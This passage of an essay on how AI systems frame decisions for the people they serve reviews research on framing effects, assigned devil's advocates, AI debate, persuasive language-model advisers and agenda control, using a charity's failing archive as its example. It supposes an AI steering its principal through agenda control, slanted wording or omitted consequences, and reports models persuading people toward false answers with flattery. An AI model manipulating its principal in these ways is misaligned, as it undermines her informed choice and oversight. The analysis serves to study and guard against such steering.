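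It also fits LeBoeuf and Shafir's finding that enjoying effortful thought helped people only once they had seen both descriptions. An AI that wants its principal to reflect should therefore give her both descriptions first. It can then ask for her reasons before she chooses, and let her start with whichever plan she likes.

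## Does an adviser assigned to argue the alternative help?

In the experiments on listing reasons, people had to think of the opposing arguments themselves, and they often started from the frame. Another person, or a second AI, might start somewhere else. Suppose the AI's message to the charity's director says only that Plan A saves 3,000 records. An adversarial adviser would notice that the message favours Plan A and argue for Plan B.

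Research on credible advice and on competing frames measured whether hearing from someone else reduces framing effects. Studies of devil's advocates and AI debates measured how an assigned opponent changes outcomes such as decision accuracy, reliance on AI and satisfaction. They didn't compare answers to a gain frame with answers to a loss frame.

### Advice from a trusted source

In two experiments published in 2001, Druckman found that credible advice, meaning advice from a source people have reason to trust, reduced or removed known framing effects. Such advice gives people a reason to choose that doesn't depend on how the options are described. If the charity's archivist recommends Plan A, the director can follow that recommendation whether the AI's message mentions the records saved or the records lost.

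Suppose a share *q* of people follow the adviser whatever the frame, and the rest respond to the frame as before. The framing effect then falls from *F*₀ to

*F*₁ = (1 − *q*)·*F*₀.

In the original disease problem, the gap between the two wordings was 50 percentage points. If 60 per cent of people followed the adviser whichever wording they saw, the gap would fall to 20 points, but everyone else would be just as sensitive to the wording as before. The adviser's influence would replace some of the wording's influence, which is an improvement only if the adviser is well informed and wants what the principal wants.

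A trusted adviser recommends the same plan however the AI words its message, while an adversarial adviser changes sides with the wording, so their effects have to be calculated differently. Suppose that in the disease problem the adversarial adviser argues for the gamble in the gain frame and for the sure option in the loss frame, and each time persuades the same share of the people who disagree with the adviser.

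| Share of opponents persuaded | Sure option, gain frame | Sure option, loss frame | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| One-third | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| Two-thirds | 24% | 74% | −50 points |

An adviser who persuades a third of those who disagree exactly cancels the framing effect. One who persuades two-thirds reverses it, so people follow the adviser's side as strongly as they had followed the frame. Nobody can set an adviser's persuasiveness correctly in advance, so a single opposing adviser is a crude way to correct a slanted message.

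### When frames compete

The alternative is to let people hear both sides, as they normally do in politics. Chong and Druckman argued in 2007 that researchers had neglected this situation. According to adambrown.info's summary, *Chong and Druckman framing public opinion in competitive democracies*, they argued that most earlier experiments showed people either one side's frame or no frame, which exaggerated how much framing matters outside the laboratory.

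Chong and Druckman tested competing frames in experiments on two issues, limits on urban growth and a rally by an extremist group. Competition changed the influence of framing but didn't eliminate it. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it.

One frame for urban growth limits is about protecting green spaces and another is about money. Because these frames raise different considerations, the results are better evidence about competing arguments than about equivalent wordings such as "saved" and "lost".

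They do suggest how an adversarial adviser could fail. The AI might write a vivid paragraph about the researchers who depend on the 3,000 records, and the adviser might reply only that Plan B has advantages too. The director would then have heard from both sides but have only one real argument to consider. Repeating the weak reply three times wouldn't help much. The adviser needs the same information as the AI, and enough skill and space to use it.

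### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

Organisations have long appointed a devil's advocate, a person whose job is to criticise the plan everyone else favours. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that using one generally led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. However, in 2001 Nemeth and colleagues found role-played dissent less effective than sincere dissent.

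One reason is that sincere dissent is itself evidence. Suppose a trustee who has studied the archive plans would speak up for Plan B 60 per cent of the time if it suited the charity better, and 20 per cent of the time if it didn't. Her dissent is then three times as likely when Plan B is the better plan. If the director thought each plan equally likely to be better, learning that this trustee favours Plan B should raise the probability she gives it from 50 to 75 per cent, even before she hears any reasons. But if the chair had told the trustee to argue for Plan B, the trustee would have done so whichever plan was better, and the director could learn only from her arguments.

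Listeners are therefore partly right to give an assigned adviser less weight, but they are wrong to ignore good arguments because they see the exercise as a formality. The adviser may encourage this by arguing half-heartedly or by raising objections that no one who believed in Plan B would choose.

A charity could make an assigned adviser more persuasive by hiding the assignment, but its director would then mistake the adviser's position for a considered opinion. An AI asking her for a decision should tell her that the adviser was instructed to take that side, because hiding this would be another way of steering her.

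### An AI that challenges one person

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tested an AI devil's advocate with 140 online participants. The task was to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants classified each item alone, received help from an AI, and then gave a final answer. The AI played one of three roles:

- A recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
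- An analyser highlighted the evidence for and against every category and marked two as likely, but didn't recommend one.
- A devil's advocate highlighted only the evidence against the participant's own choice, and suggested another category to consider. It did this even when the participant had picked the category that the model itself predicted.

Some participants had help from a model that classified 90 per cent of the items correctly, and others from a model that classified 65 per cent correctly. People working alone classified about 80 per cent correctly. The table lists the main significant differences.

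| | More accurate model (90%) | Less accurate model (65%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Recommender beat both other roles | Analyser beat devil's advocate |
| Over-reliance | Devil's advocate lower than analyser | Devil's advocate and analyser lower than recommender |
| Under-reliance | Recommender lower than both other roles | Higher with devil's advocate |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance whichever model people used. The evidence for the reduction is less consistent than this suggests, because the significant comparison was with a different role for each model. The evidence is also limited for the more accurate model, which misclassified only two of the 20 items. Each group had about 23 people, so its rate of over-reliance with that model comes from fewer than 50 decisions.

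The way Ma and colleagues define the two errors explains why reducing over-reliance may not improve decisions overall. They measure over-reliance (*O*) as the share of wrong final answers on items where the model was wrong, and under-reliance (*U*) as the share of wrong final answers on items where it was right. If the model is right with probability *a*, the overall share of wrong answers is

(1 − *a*)·*O* + *a*·*U*.

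With a 90 per cent accurate model, a nine-point cut in over-reliance only makes up for a one-point rise in under-reliance. With a 65 per cent accurate model, a 13-point cut makes up for a seven-point rise. An adviser who opposes every choice will therefore tend to do harm when the principal and the main AI are usually right.

The analyser's success with the weaker model is more relevant to framing than any of the devil's advocate results. Like a both-frames question, the analyser presented the good and bad points of every option, regardless of what the person had already chosen. With the weaker model, participants also felt most in control when they used the analyser. They were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, whichever model it used.

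### An AI that challenges a group

A devil's advocate has a second purpose, which is to counter a group's pressure on its members to agree. If nine of the charity's trustees favour Plan A, the tenth may keep quiet about her doubts. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* notes that a human devil's advocate can encourage discussion but risks losing the group's acceptance. An AI has no standing among the trustees to lose, although its objections are no more sincere than those of a human devil's advocate.

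In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 Korean participants into 12 online groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received part of the payment. The seniors' background information favoured a stable choice, while the junior's favoured an ambitious one. Each group discussed two workplace decisions, such as whom to promote, once with an AI devil's advocate and once without.

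About every eight messages, one component of the AI system summarised the group's emerging opinion. A second wrote a counterargument in a sympathetic tone, often as a question. A third compared this with earlier counterarguments to avoid repetition.

Participants rated their experience on seven-point scales. The table gives the average ratings.

| | Juniors without AI | Juniors with AI | Seniors without AI | Seniors with AI |
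|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Mental workload | 4.37 | 4.53 | 3.79 | 3.98 |

Both kinds of satisfaction rose significantly for juniors and seniors. Psychological safety (roughly, how safe people feel speaking up) and workload did not change significantly. With only 12 juniors, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement in how safe they felt or a real increase in workload.

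The interviews more directly support the idea that the AI made room for a minority view. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion", and another felt that the AI gave minority opinions a little more power. But a senior said he had increasingly ignored its interventions as the discussion went on. Another participant thought the group would do better to save its energy if the AI wasn't going to change the outcome.

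Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the groups made better decisions. Satisfaction doesn't show this, since people may like a discussion that leads them to a poor choice. Still, a counterargument may give a doubter on a body of trustees an opening to speak. This matters when an AI is about to report a unanimous decision, because it should first check whether the trustees really agree.

### Arguments for both answers

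In a proposal called debate, two copies of an AI model argue for different answers, and a person with less knowledge of the subject acts as judge. Its supporters hope to use it to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check directly. It can work only if true arguments are, on average, more persuasive than false ones.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple version of this. In the first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, chatted with a language model, and then could revise their answer. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. When the researchers asked it directly, it had got exactly three of each person's four questions right. Before the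 chat, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

| | One conversation | Both arguments, then conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Average shift towards the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The four-point difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and neither group beat the model's own 75 per cent. Reading both arguments did make people less inclined to adopt the model's answer. After an average shift, someone who started at 50 per cent confidence in that answer would end at about 83 per cent in the first group and about 74 per cent in the second.

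Recchia and colleagues found that the more cautious group did better when the model was wrong, but they hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation. They found no corresponding loss of accuracy when the model was right. In an earlier study by Kenton and colleagues, which used weak language models as judges, two-sided arguments also helped when the supervised model was wrong, but they reduced accuracy when it was right.

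However, the arguments made people's confidence less accurate, as measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true. The group that read both arguments scored worse because they doubted the model more often, although it was right on three questions out of four. Recchia and colleagues note that this result may not hold where the model makes more mistakes.

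Participants across both groups got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had originally been wrong, but some of these successes had little to do with the opposing arguments. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer by the time of the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in its answers or worked out the right answer by questioning the model in several ways. This skill is useful, but it would be less effective with a model that is consistently wrong.

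A second study tested whether people could do without an opposing argument if they had time to check the facts. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the freelancers also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Legal, medical and language experts thought that wherever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one of these points could lead a reader towards the right answer. But the freelancers with the list answered 73 per cent of questions correctly, and those without it 74 per cent. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

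That outcome is a reason not to replace an adversarial adviser with a list of things to verify, even if the list is easier to produce. A principal working from the list still starts from the AI's position, and she may stop checking when she finds something that supports it.

### Can a good advocate make a bad option look even?

The main objection to an adversarial adviser is that a skilled advocate for a bad plan might persuade the principal to adopt it, or at least convince her that the choice is closer than it is. Recent evidence on language models makes this a serious concern. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* cites other researchers' finding that language models are as effective as expert debaters at changing political opinions.

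Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran experiments that come close to testing a lone adversarial adviser, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, whether true or false. Participants knew that the adviser might be wrong, but not that it had instructions. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the participant's answer.

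In the first experiment, with 123 students, the fifth question was one the participant was unsure about. The model argued against the participant's answer, and its side was correct about half of the time. It persuaded the participant in 79 per cent of cases, whereas people this unsure would have switched about 40 per cent of the time by chance. It succeeded in 76 per cent of cases when it argued for the truth and 82 per cent when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that chance could explain. Hearing the model's strong case raised participants' average confidence on these questions from 21 to 76 per cent but did not improve their accuracy, which went from 51 to 47 per cent.

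Jones and colleagues also varied how reliable the model had been in the first four conversations, and whether participants learned the correct answer after each one. A third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. Participants had answered the fifth question correctly and with great confidence, so the model always had to defend a false answer. The table shows how often the model succeeded.

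| Final question | Told correct answers after each conversation? | Model previously always right | Model previously half right | Model previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confidently right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Participant confidently right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

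Participants trusted an unreliable model less when they learned the correct answers. Otherwise, its record had no detectable effect on how persuasive it was at the end, and a model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded almost half of the participants to abandon answers they had been confident about.

Much of the harm came from the arguments themselves. In the third experiment, the AI persuaded 42 per cent of the participants who talked to it, compared with 17 per cent of those who only read that it considered a particular answer correct. In a fourth experiment, participants adopted the language model's answers 83 per cent of the time and a human adviser's 65 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

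The participants' first conversations are somewhat reassuring. They concerned questions the participants felt sure about, and took place before the model had a track record. Across the first two experiments, the model changed people's minds in 84 per cent of these cases when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong, so people could apparently use what they knew to detect some bad arguments. But on a technical question about storage arrays, the charity's director is more like the participants who were unsure.

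Most people who change their minds after hearing a single adviser have heard a proper case for only one side. In these experiments, nobody defended the participant's original answer. The usual proposal is to give each side an adviser, so that the judge can compare the best case for both. Recchia and colleagues provide the closest test, and their results only partly support this. People who had read both arguments were less easily persuaded of the model's answer, which probably helped them when it was wrong. But they weren't significantly more accurate overall, and they doubted the model too much when it was right.

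The objection is strong against a lone opponent and weaker against a pair of opposing advisers, but it still applies to the pair. When the director sees two paragraphs of equal length and quality, she may reasonably infer that the plans are about equally good, just as she might infer something from "saves" or "loses". That inference is fair for the two archive plans, since each saves 3,000 records on average. It would be false if the second paragraph defended leaving the array alone, which would lose everything. An AI shouldn't assign an adviser to defend an option that the facts rule out, but it should say why it left that option out so that the principal can object.

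It also matters what the advisers disagree about. In these studies of accuracy, every question had a right answer, and a persuasive adviser could lead people away from it. Whether a full repair has a one-in-three chance of success also has a right answer, and the director can't find it by judging which adviser writes better. But she is the authority on whether the charity should accept a large risk of losing everything for a chance of saving everything, because that depends on the charity's values. The AI should therefore establish the facts first and have both advisers argue from them. If they dispute the odds, she needs evidence, such as the recovery firm's past results, rather than more argument.

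For the archive, the AI could add this to its both-frames question:

> We told an AI to make the best case for each plan, so neither argument is a recommendation. **For Plan A:** This plan guarantees that 3,000 records survive. Plan B is more likely than not to leave the charity with none, and the lost records could never be recovered. **For Plan B:** Only this plan can save the whole archive. Plan A gives up 6,000 records for certain, and nobody can be sure which ones future researchers will need.

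Both paragraphs use the figures in the question, and each gives its plan's main attraction and the other plan's main drawback. A random draw can decide which comes first. The advisers should not flatter the director or tell her what a sensible person would do. A short written case is also safer than an open conversation, because conversations were much more persuasive than a bare statement in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, though they did not test a written argument.

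If the AI has its own view, it should hold it back until the director has read both cases. Recchia and colleagues explain that a debate judge should ideally not know which side the model favours, because people tend to give more weight to whatever supports their existing beliefs. The director can still ask for a recommendation afterwards. As ordinary advice, it would deserve more or less weight depending on the adviser's record and on whether the adviser is independent of the AI that wrote the question.

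## What happens when principals pose their own questions?

Opposing advisers can make the best case for each plan, but they argue only about the plans the AI gave them. When the principal sets the question, she chooses the subject instead of the AI. In theory this can help her a great deal, if she knows what to ask. But experiments show that people leave out much of what matters to them, and that their questions sometimes favour what they already believe.

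### What control of the question is worth

Suppose the charity spends £2,000 a year on backups. The director would ideally spend £5,000. Her AI, whose developers trained it to prevent data loss above all, favours £10,000. The AI can make one proposal, and if she refuses it, spending stays at £2,000.

The director prefers whichever amount is closer to £5,000. She now spends £2,000 a year, so she would accept any higher amount up to £8,000 rather than keep spending that. The AI can ask whether to raise spending to £7,900, and she will agree, because that is £2,900 from her ideal instead of £3,000. If she had set the question herself, and asked what £5,000 a year would buy, she could have ordered that.

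Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, developed the model behind this example to explain local referendums on public spending. They call whoever writes the proposal the agenda setter, and assume the setter wants the largest budget voters will approve. A school superintendent might want this because they sincerely believe schools are good for the community, and the AI in the example needn't deceive anyone either.

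How much the setter can get depends on what the principal is left with if she refuses. If her ideal amount is *p* and refusing leaves her with a smaller amount *q*, she will accept anything up to 2*p* − *q*.

| Spending after a refusal | Most the director would accept | What the AI can get |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £10,000 | Just under £10,000 |
| £2,000 | £8,000 | Just under £8,000 |
| £4,000 | £6,000 | Just under £6,000 |
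| £5,000 | £5,000 | No increase |

Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that most voters may be better off if the setter can raise some tax without their approval, because a refusal then no longer leaves them with nothing. Similarly, if the charity let the AI spend up to £4,000 a year on backups without asking, the most the AI could get from a single proposal would fall from nearly £8,000 to nearly £6,000. With the failing archive, by contrast, refusing every plan means losing all 9,000 records, so an AI that offers only Plan A can expect the director to approve it even if she would much rather have something else.

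None of the remedies for wording would reveal this. The AI could describe the £7,900 proposal both by what it protects and by what it costs, ask twice, and randomize the order of "yes" and "no", and the director would still sincerely say yes every time.

The model makes several simplifying assumptions. There is only one vote, so voters can't hold out for a better offer. Everyone knows what each outcome would be, and the setter also knows the voters' preferences. Each voter has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are above or below it. The £8,000 limit also depends on the director minding overspending and underspending equally. If each pound above her ideal bothers her twice as much as each pound below it, her limit is £6,500.

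An AI may not know its principal's limit, and she can often ask it for a better option, so its power will usually be smaller than in the model. But Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the setter can't change the fallback, which an AI might be able to do, for instance by raising the problem only when the array is close to failing.

The director's £5,000 also depends on the assumption that she knows this option exists and what it would buy. Even if she misjudges the charity's needs and orders £3,500 of backups, she ends up £1,500 from her ideal, which is still better than £2,900. She gains from setting the question as long as her mistake is smaller than the gap between her ideal and the fallback.

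Boards of trustees are also vulnerable to agenda control. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda appears to be enough to control what a group decides. The width of that range was not yet known.

### What people leave off their own lists

A principal may know what she wants and still fail to write it down. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then read a list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked those that matched something they had already written. Two groups considered their recent choice of an MBA programme, and the third considered the summer internship they were choosing at the time.

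| | MBA programme, full-time students (62) | MBA programme, executives (70) | Internship (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant objectives they had listed | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Relevant objectives they had left out | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Left out their most important objective | 10% | 35% | Not reported |
| Left out at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | Not reported |

The students choosing an internship had a week to think and got a reminder during that week, but they listed fewer than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The executives ranked their objectives about a week after listing them, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. This may be why their top-ranked objectives included more that they had originally left out.

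Ticking a box is easier than thinking of an objective, and a list can make an objective seem important when it would never have affected the choice. The internship study is somewhat reassuring because students did not rate everything highly. On a scale from 1 to 9, they gave an average importance of 7.4 to the objectives they had listed, 6.8 to those they had left out, and 2.9 to one about mentoring other employees, which the researchers had added as a check. But the students had already ticked the other objectives as relevant, so some gap was to be expected. The three studies did not test whether a fuller list changed anyone's decision.

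Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for ways to get people to list more of their objectives. In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives each for an internship, then received one of six requests to add more.

| Request | Average number added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
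| Add any more, after reading that people usually list fewer than half | 2.77 |
| The same, but add at least three | 3.08 |
| The same, but add at least six | 3.90 |
| The same, but add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Add any more, after the same message and with four categories to consider | 3.56 |

Politely asking people to look again at their lists of objectives produced few additions. Telling them that the lists were probably half finished produced five times as many, and setting a demanding target produced even more. On average, students rated the additions as highly as their original objectives.

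Giving people examples may make it harder for them to identify their own objectives. In another experiment, with 158 students, those who saw four sample objectives before writing their own missed 10.8 relevant objectives on average, compared with 7.9 among students who got no help. All four examples concerned the quality or standing of the school, and Bond and colleagues suggest that people may have become fixated on them. An AI that begins, "For example, you may want to save as many records as possible", could likewise narrow the director's thinking toward an objective the AI chose.

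Bond and colleagues therefore advise people to write their own list before consulting a ready-made one. For a group, they recommend that members each write a list alone before any discussion and then combine their lists. The charity's ten trustees would probably produce a much fuller list this way than the director could by herself.

### Prompt lists for patients

Doctors and researchers have tried a compromise called a question prompt list, which suggests questions patients might want to ask and lets them choose. Most of the evidence comes from cancer care.

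The lists seem to make patients ask slightly more questions. *Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, pooled nine studies and found an increase of 0.24 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.48). The increase was clearer when the list came with instructions (0.31, interval 0.10 to 0.52) and not significant when patients got only the list. The results with and without instructions come from different trials, so something other than the instructions may explain the difference.

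There is less evidence that patients learn more. *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients*, a guideline from the Italian Medical Oncology Association, summarises an earlier review in which four studies measured recall, and two of them found a significant improvement when the doctor endorsed the list. Two of nine trials found lower anxiety a few weeks later, while two found that anxiety rose immediately after the consultation and had fallen again a week later. The guideline recommends giving patients a list at their first visits and having the oncologist encourage its use.

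Consultations don't necessarily get longer when patients ask more questions. The meta-analysis found no significant difference in length across seven studies. *The Question‐prompt list (QPL)* describes one trial in which consultations became longer, and another in which they became shorter when the oncologist promoted the list. The researchers in the second trial thought this was because patients had clarified their questions beforehand, and addressing these directly avoided roundabout discussion. An AI could get the same benefit by telling the director that it expects questions and will answer them before asking her to choose.

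Patients rarely ask about some subjects even when they have the chance. In *Promoting patient participation and shortening cancer consultations*, a randomised trial, 318 patients asked 3,493 questions. Nearly half were about treatment, and only 122 (3.5 per cent) were about prognosis. Some patients may not have wanted to know their prognosis, while others may have wanted to but been afraid to ask. The number of questions doesn't show which, so an AI shouldn't infer from a principal's silence on a subject that it doesn't matter to her.

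A shorter list is easier to use. *Can consumers learn to ask three questions to improve shared decision making?* tested three set questions with 121 primary care patients. Among the 63 who had a decision to make, 87 per cent asked at least one and 43 per cent asked all three. Among the rest, 50 per cent asked at least one and 14 per cent asked all three. The figures don't show how many would have asked the same questions without prompting.

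Whoever writes a prompt list regains some control over the agenda. The questions on the cancer lists come from analyses of real consultations or from focus groups, which is a good safeguard. If an AI offers the director a list, it should likewise take the questions from people who have faced similar decisions, such as other archivists, instead of making them up for the occasion.

### Questions that lean towards an answer

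A principal may ask about the right subject but word the question in a way that favours what she already believes. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged which way each term leaned. Between 9 and 34 per cent of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. They usually leaned towards the person's own belief, although the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

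The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 per cent said they had chosen a search term to confirm what they believed, so most of the slant seems unintentional.

A slanted search term can strongly influence what people conclude. Across six experiments with 1,658 participants, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the groups' beliefs differed by between 0.29 and 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. Since most people don't search so bluntly, these figures overstate the usual effect.

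In a more realistic test, 674 people wrote their own search terms about a food or drink. They weren't told that the researchers' search engine would return results for either its health benefits or its health risks. People shown the benefits rated its healthiness 4.30 on average, and people shown the risks rated it 3.62. The paper reports this difference as *d* = 1.97, but that figure appears to be the standard deviation. The reported test statistic implies a *d* of about 0.35.

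A slanted search term shifts beliefs through the results it returns. When the researchers gave 251 people different search terms but showed them all the same balanced results, their beliefs did not differ significantly. In another experiment, with 774 people, ChatGPT 3.5's answers to two opposite queries moved beliefs about petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy roughly half a standard deviation apart. The answers explicitly acknowledged the opposing view, so an AI can't correct a leaning question just by mentioning that others disagree.

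Prompting people to allow for how narrow their own searches were had limited success. Changing a search engine and a chatbot to give broader results shifted people's beliefs more. This puts most of the responsibility on the AI. If the director asks, "What could go wrong with the repair?", the AI should answer her, then explain what could go right with the repair and what could go wrong without it, and tell her that it has widened the question.

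People who search for themselves don't always confirm their beliefs. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* found that searching online reduced a false belief on average, whatever goal the researchers set. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to hold the belief and were told to look for support for it. But one study in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* found that looking up a news story made people more likely to rate it as true, by 7.2 percentage points for true stories and 5.7 for false or misleading ones. One possible explanation for all these results is that people tend to believe what a search returns, so the quality and range of the answers matter more than the searcher's motives.

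When people see a frame also matters. In most framing experiments, participants read whatever the researcher gives them. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, let people choose their own information during an experiment on health care policy that continued over time. These people held on to the opinion they had formed after the first frame and rejected later frames, much as people do when they have seen the early frame several times. Based on earlier research, the researchers had expected the frame's influence to fade.

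If a decision made over a few days works the same way, inviting questions after a slanted message could entrench the slant. The director should therefore have the chance to ask questions before the AI describes any plan.

### Models that accept the question's assumption

Language models can also build their answer on an assumption in the question. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available models on cases from law, finance and medicine. In one case, somebody wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, which is correctly classified as a question about courts. The researchers kept the facts the same but asked the question in different ways. Some versions were neutral, while others named the right answer ("Is this a courts question?") or a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?").

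The models answered 55 to 62 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly after neutral wording, 70 to 90 per cent after wording that favoured the right answer, and 48 to 62 per cent after wording that favoured a wrong one. All but two models did worse after wording that favoured a wrong answer than after neutral wording.

The higher scores after a correct hint don't show better understanding, because the models also tended to accept wrong hints. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was right 84 per cent of the time when the question named the right answer and 34 per cent when it named a wrong one. If all its errors in the second case came from accepting the hint, it would agree with 84 per cent of correct assumptions and 66 per cent of incorrect ones. A director who was 50 per cent confident in her assumption should be only 56 per cent confident after such a model agreed with her.

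A slanted question reduced the models' accuracy much more than a slanted reason did. The models were right 28 to 61 per cent of the time when the question named a wrong answer, and 67 to 85 per cent of the time when a neutral question came with a reason that pointed towards one. So it is safer for the director to mention what she has noticed than what she has concluded. For example, "The warning light on the controller is flashing. What is causing the failure?" is a better question than "Is the controller causing the failure?"

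Kim and colleagues distinguish this effect from sycophancy, in which a model puts the user's approval before accuracy, for example by giving way when the user expresses an opinion or objects to an answer. In their experiment, the user did neither, and the assumption was part of the question. A principal who hides her preferences can therefore still get an answer that repeats her own assumption. This effect is also separate from any sensitivity models have to gain and loss wording.

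These figures may not apply to the strongest current systems. The models tested had at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and had to answer in a few words without reasoning first. Within each family, larger models were more consistently correct on multiple-choice questions with wrong hints. But on yes/no questions, none of the nine models answered every version of even one case correctly.

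### Principal first, AI second

The evidence so far favours having the principal state her aims and questions before she sees any plan, and then having the AI add what is missing. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with 21 people on a simulated trading platform. Participants chose among 31 investment funds for a cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio for about ten years.

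Each participant used two AI assistants. RecommendAI suggested funds that would suit the portfolio. ExtendAI first asked participants to write down what they planned to buy or sell, and why. It then returned their text with its comments inserted in bold next to the relevant reasoning.

ExtendAI fitted better with people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes. RecommendAI provided more new ideas and took less mental effort, and participants were evenly split over which they preferred. With only 21 people and no single correct portfolio, the difference in outcomes is weak evidence that ExtendAI improves decisions. The difference in new ideas suggests a drawback of ExtendAI's method, because comments on someone's reasoning tend to stay close to it. If the director writes only about how many records the charity can save, the AI may comment only on numbers.

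An AI can reduce this problem by commenting on what she wrote and then listing separately anything she did not mention. For the archive, it could begin with a message that contains no plans:

> The archive's storage array is failing, and we need your decision by Friday. Before we describe any plans, please list what you most want to protect and what you want to know. People usually leave out about half of what matters to them, so when you think you have finished, please try to double your list.

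The director might ask whether copies of any records exist elsewhere, and whether the charity can choose which 3,000 records Plan A saves. The second answer could matter more than whether the plans are described in terms of records "saved" or "lost". If only a few hundred records are irreplaceable and Plan A can save all of them, the case for gambling on Plan B is much weaker. An AI that had reduced the decision to numbers of records might never have raised this.

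After answering her questions, the AI would add its own points under a separate heading, so that she could see which points came from her and which came from the AI. It would ask for a decision only after that, using a question that presents both frames and includes any workable plan she has suggested.

The AI's additions give it back some influence, but the director no longer faces a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. In the backup example, the AI might respond to her £5,000 plan by explaining what £10,000 would buy. That may persuade her to spend more. If it doesn't, she can still order the £5,000 plan, whereas refusing the AI's single proposal would have left her with £2,000.

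### What nobody thinks to ask

The business students recognised many of their missing objectives as soon as they saw them, but a principal can't recognise or ask about a consequence she doesn't know is possible. Suppose the failing array also holds the only keys to the charity's encrypted payroll files. The director has never heard of these keys, so she asks about records, costs and deadlines, and the AI answers every question accurately. Telling her that her list is half finished won't help, because the missing item isn't in her memory. Romer and Rosenthal's voters don't have this problem, because the model assumes they know what each outcome would be.

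She can, however, ask about a kind of consequence without knowing an example. "What else will stop working?" covers the keys. She might also ask what the charity could never undo, who outside it would be affected, and what a specialist would want to know before choosing. She could write such questions once and require the AI to answer them before every major decision. In the experiments by Bond and colleagues, categories added little once people knew that their lists were incomplete. But those people were searching their own memories, and the experiments did not test using categories to direct an AI's search.

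The answers she gets would still depend on the AI. Any repair has too many effects to list, so the AI has to judge which are worth mentioning, and a broad question gives it back some control over the agenda. If it doesn't mention the keys, she can't tell whether it overlooked them or deliberately left them out. When the stakes are high, she should ask the same broad questions of someone who doesn't rely on the AI for information, such as the engineer who installed the array.

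## Can the AI that asks the question also correct its framing?

An engineer can confirm the facts about the storage array without relying on the AI, but the AI will usually still write the question. The simplest protection would be to have the AI check its own wording, but whether this works depends on why the wording is slanted. If the AI has only picked up a slant from a supplier's email, a reminder or a rewriting step might remove it. But the AI may also gain from a particular answer, for example because its developer trained it to complete repairs itself. A self-check would then help much less, because the slant serves the AI's own aims.

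### Models react to frames too

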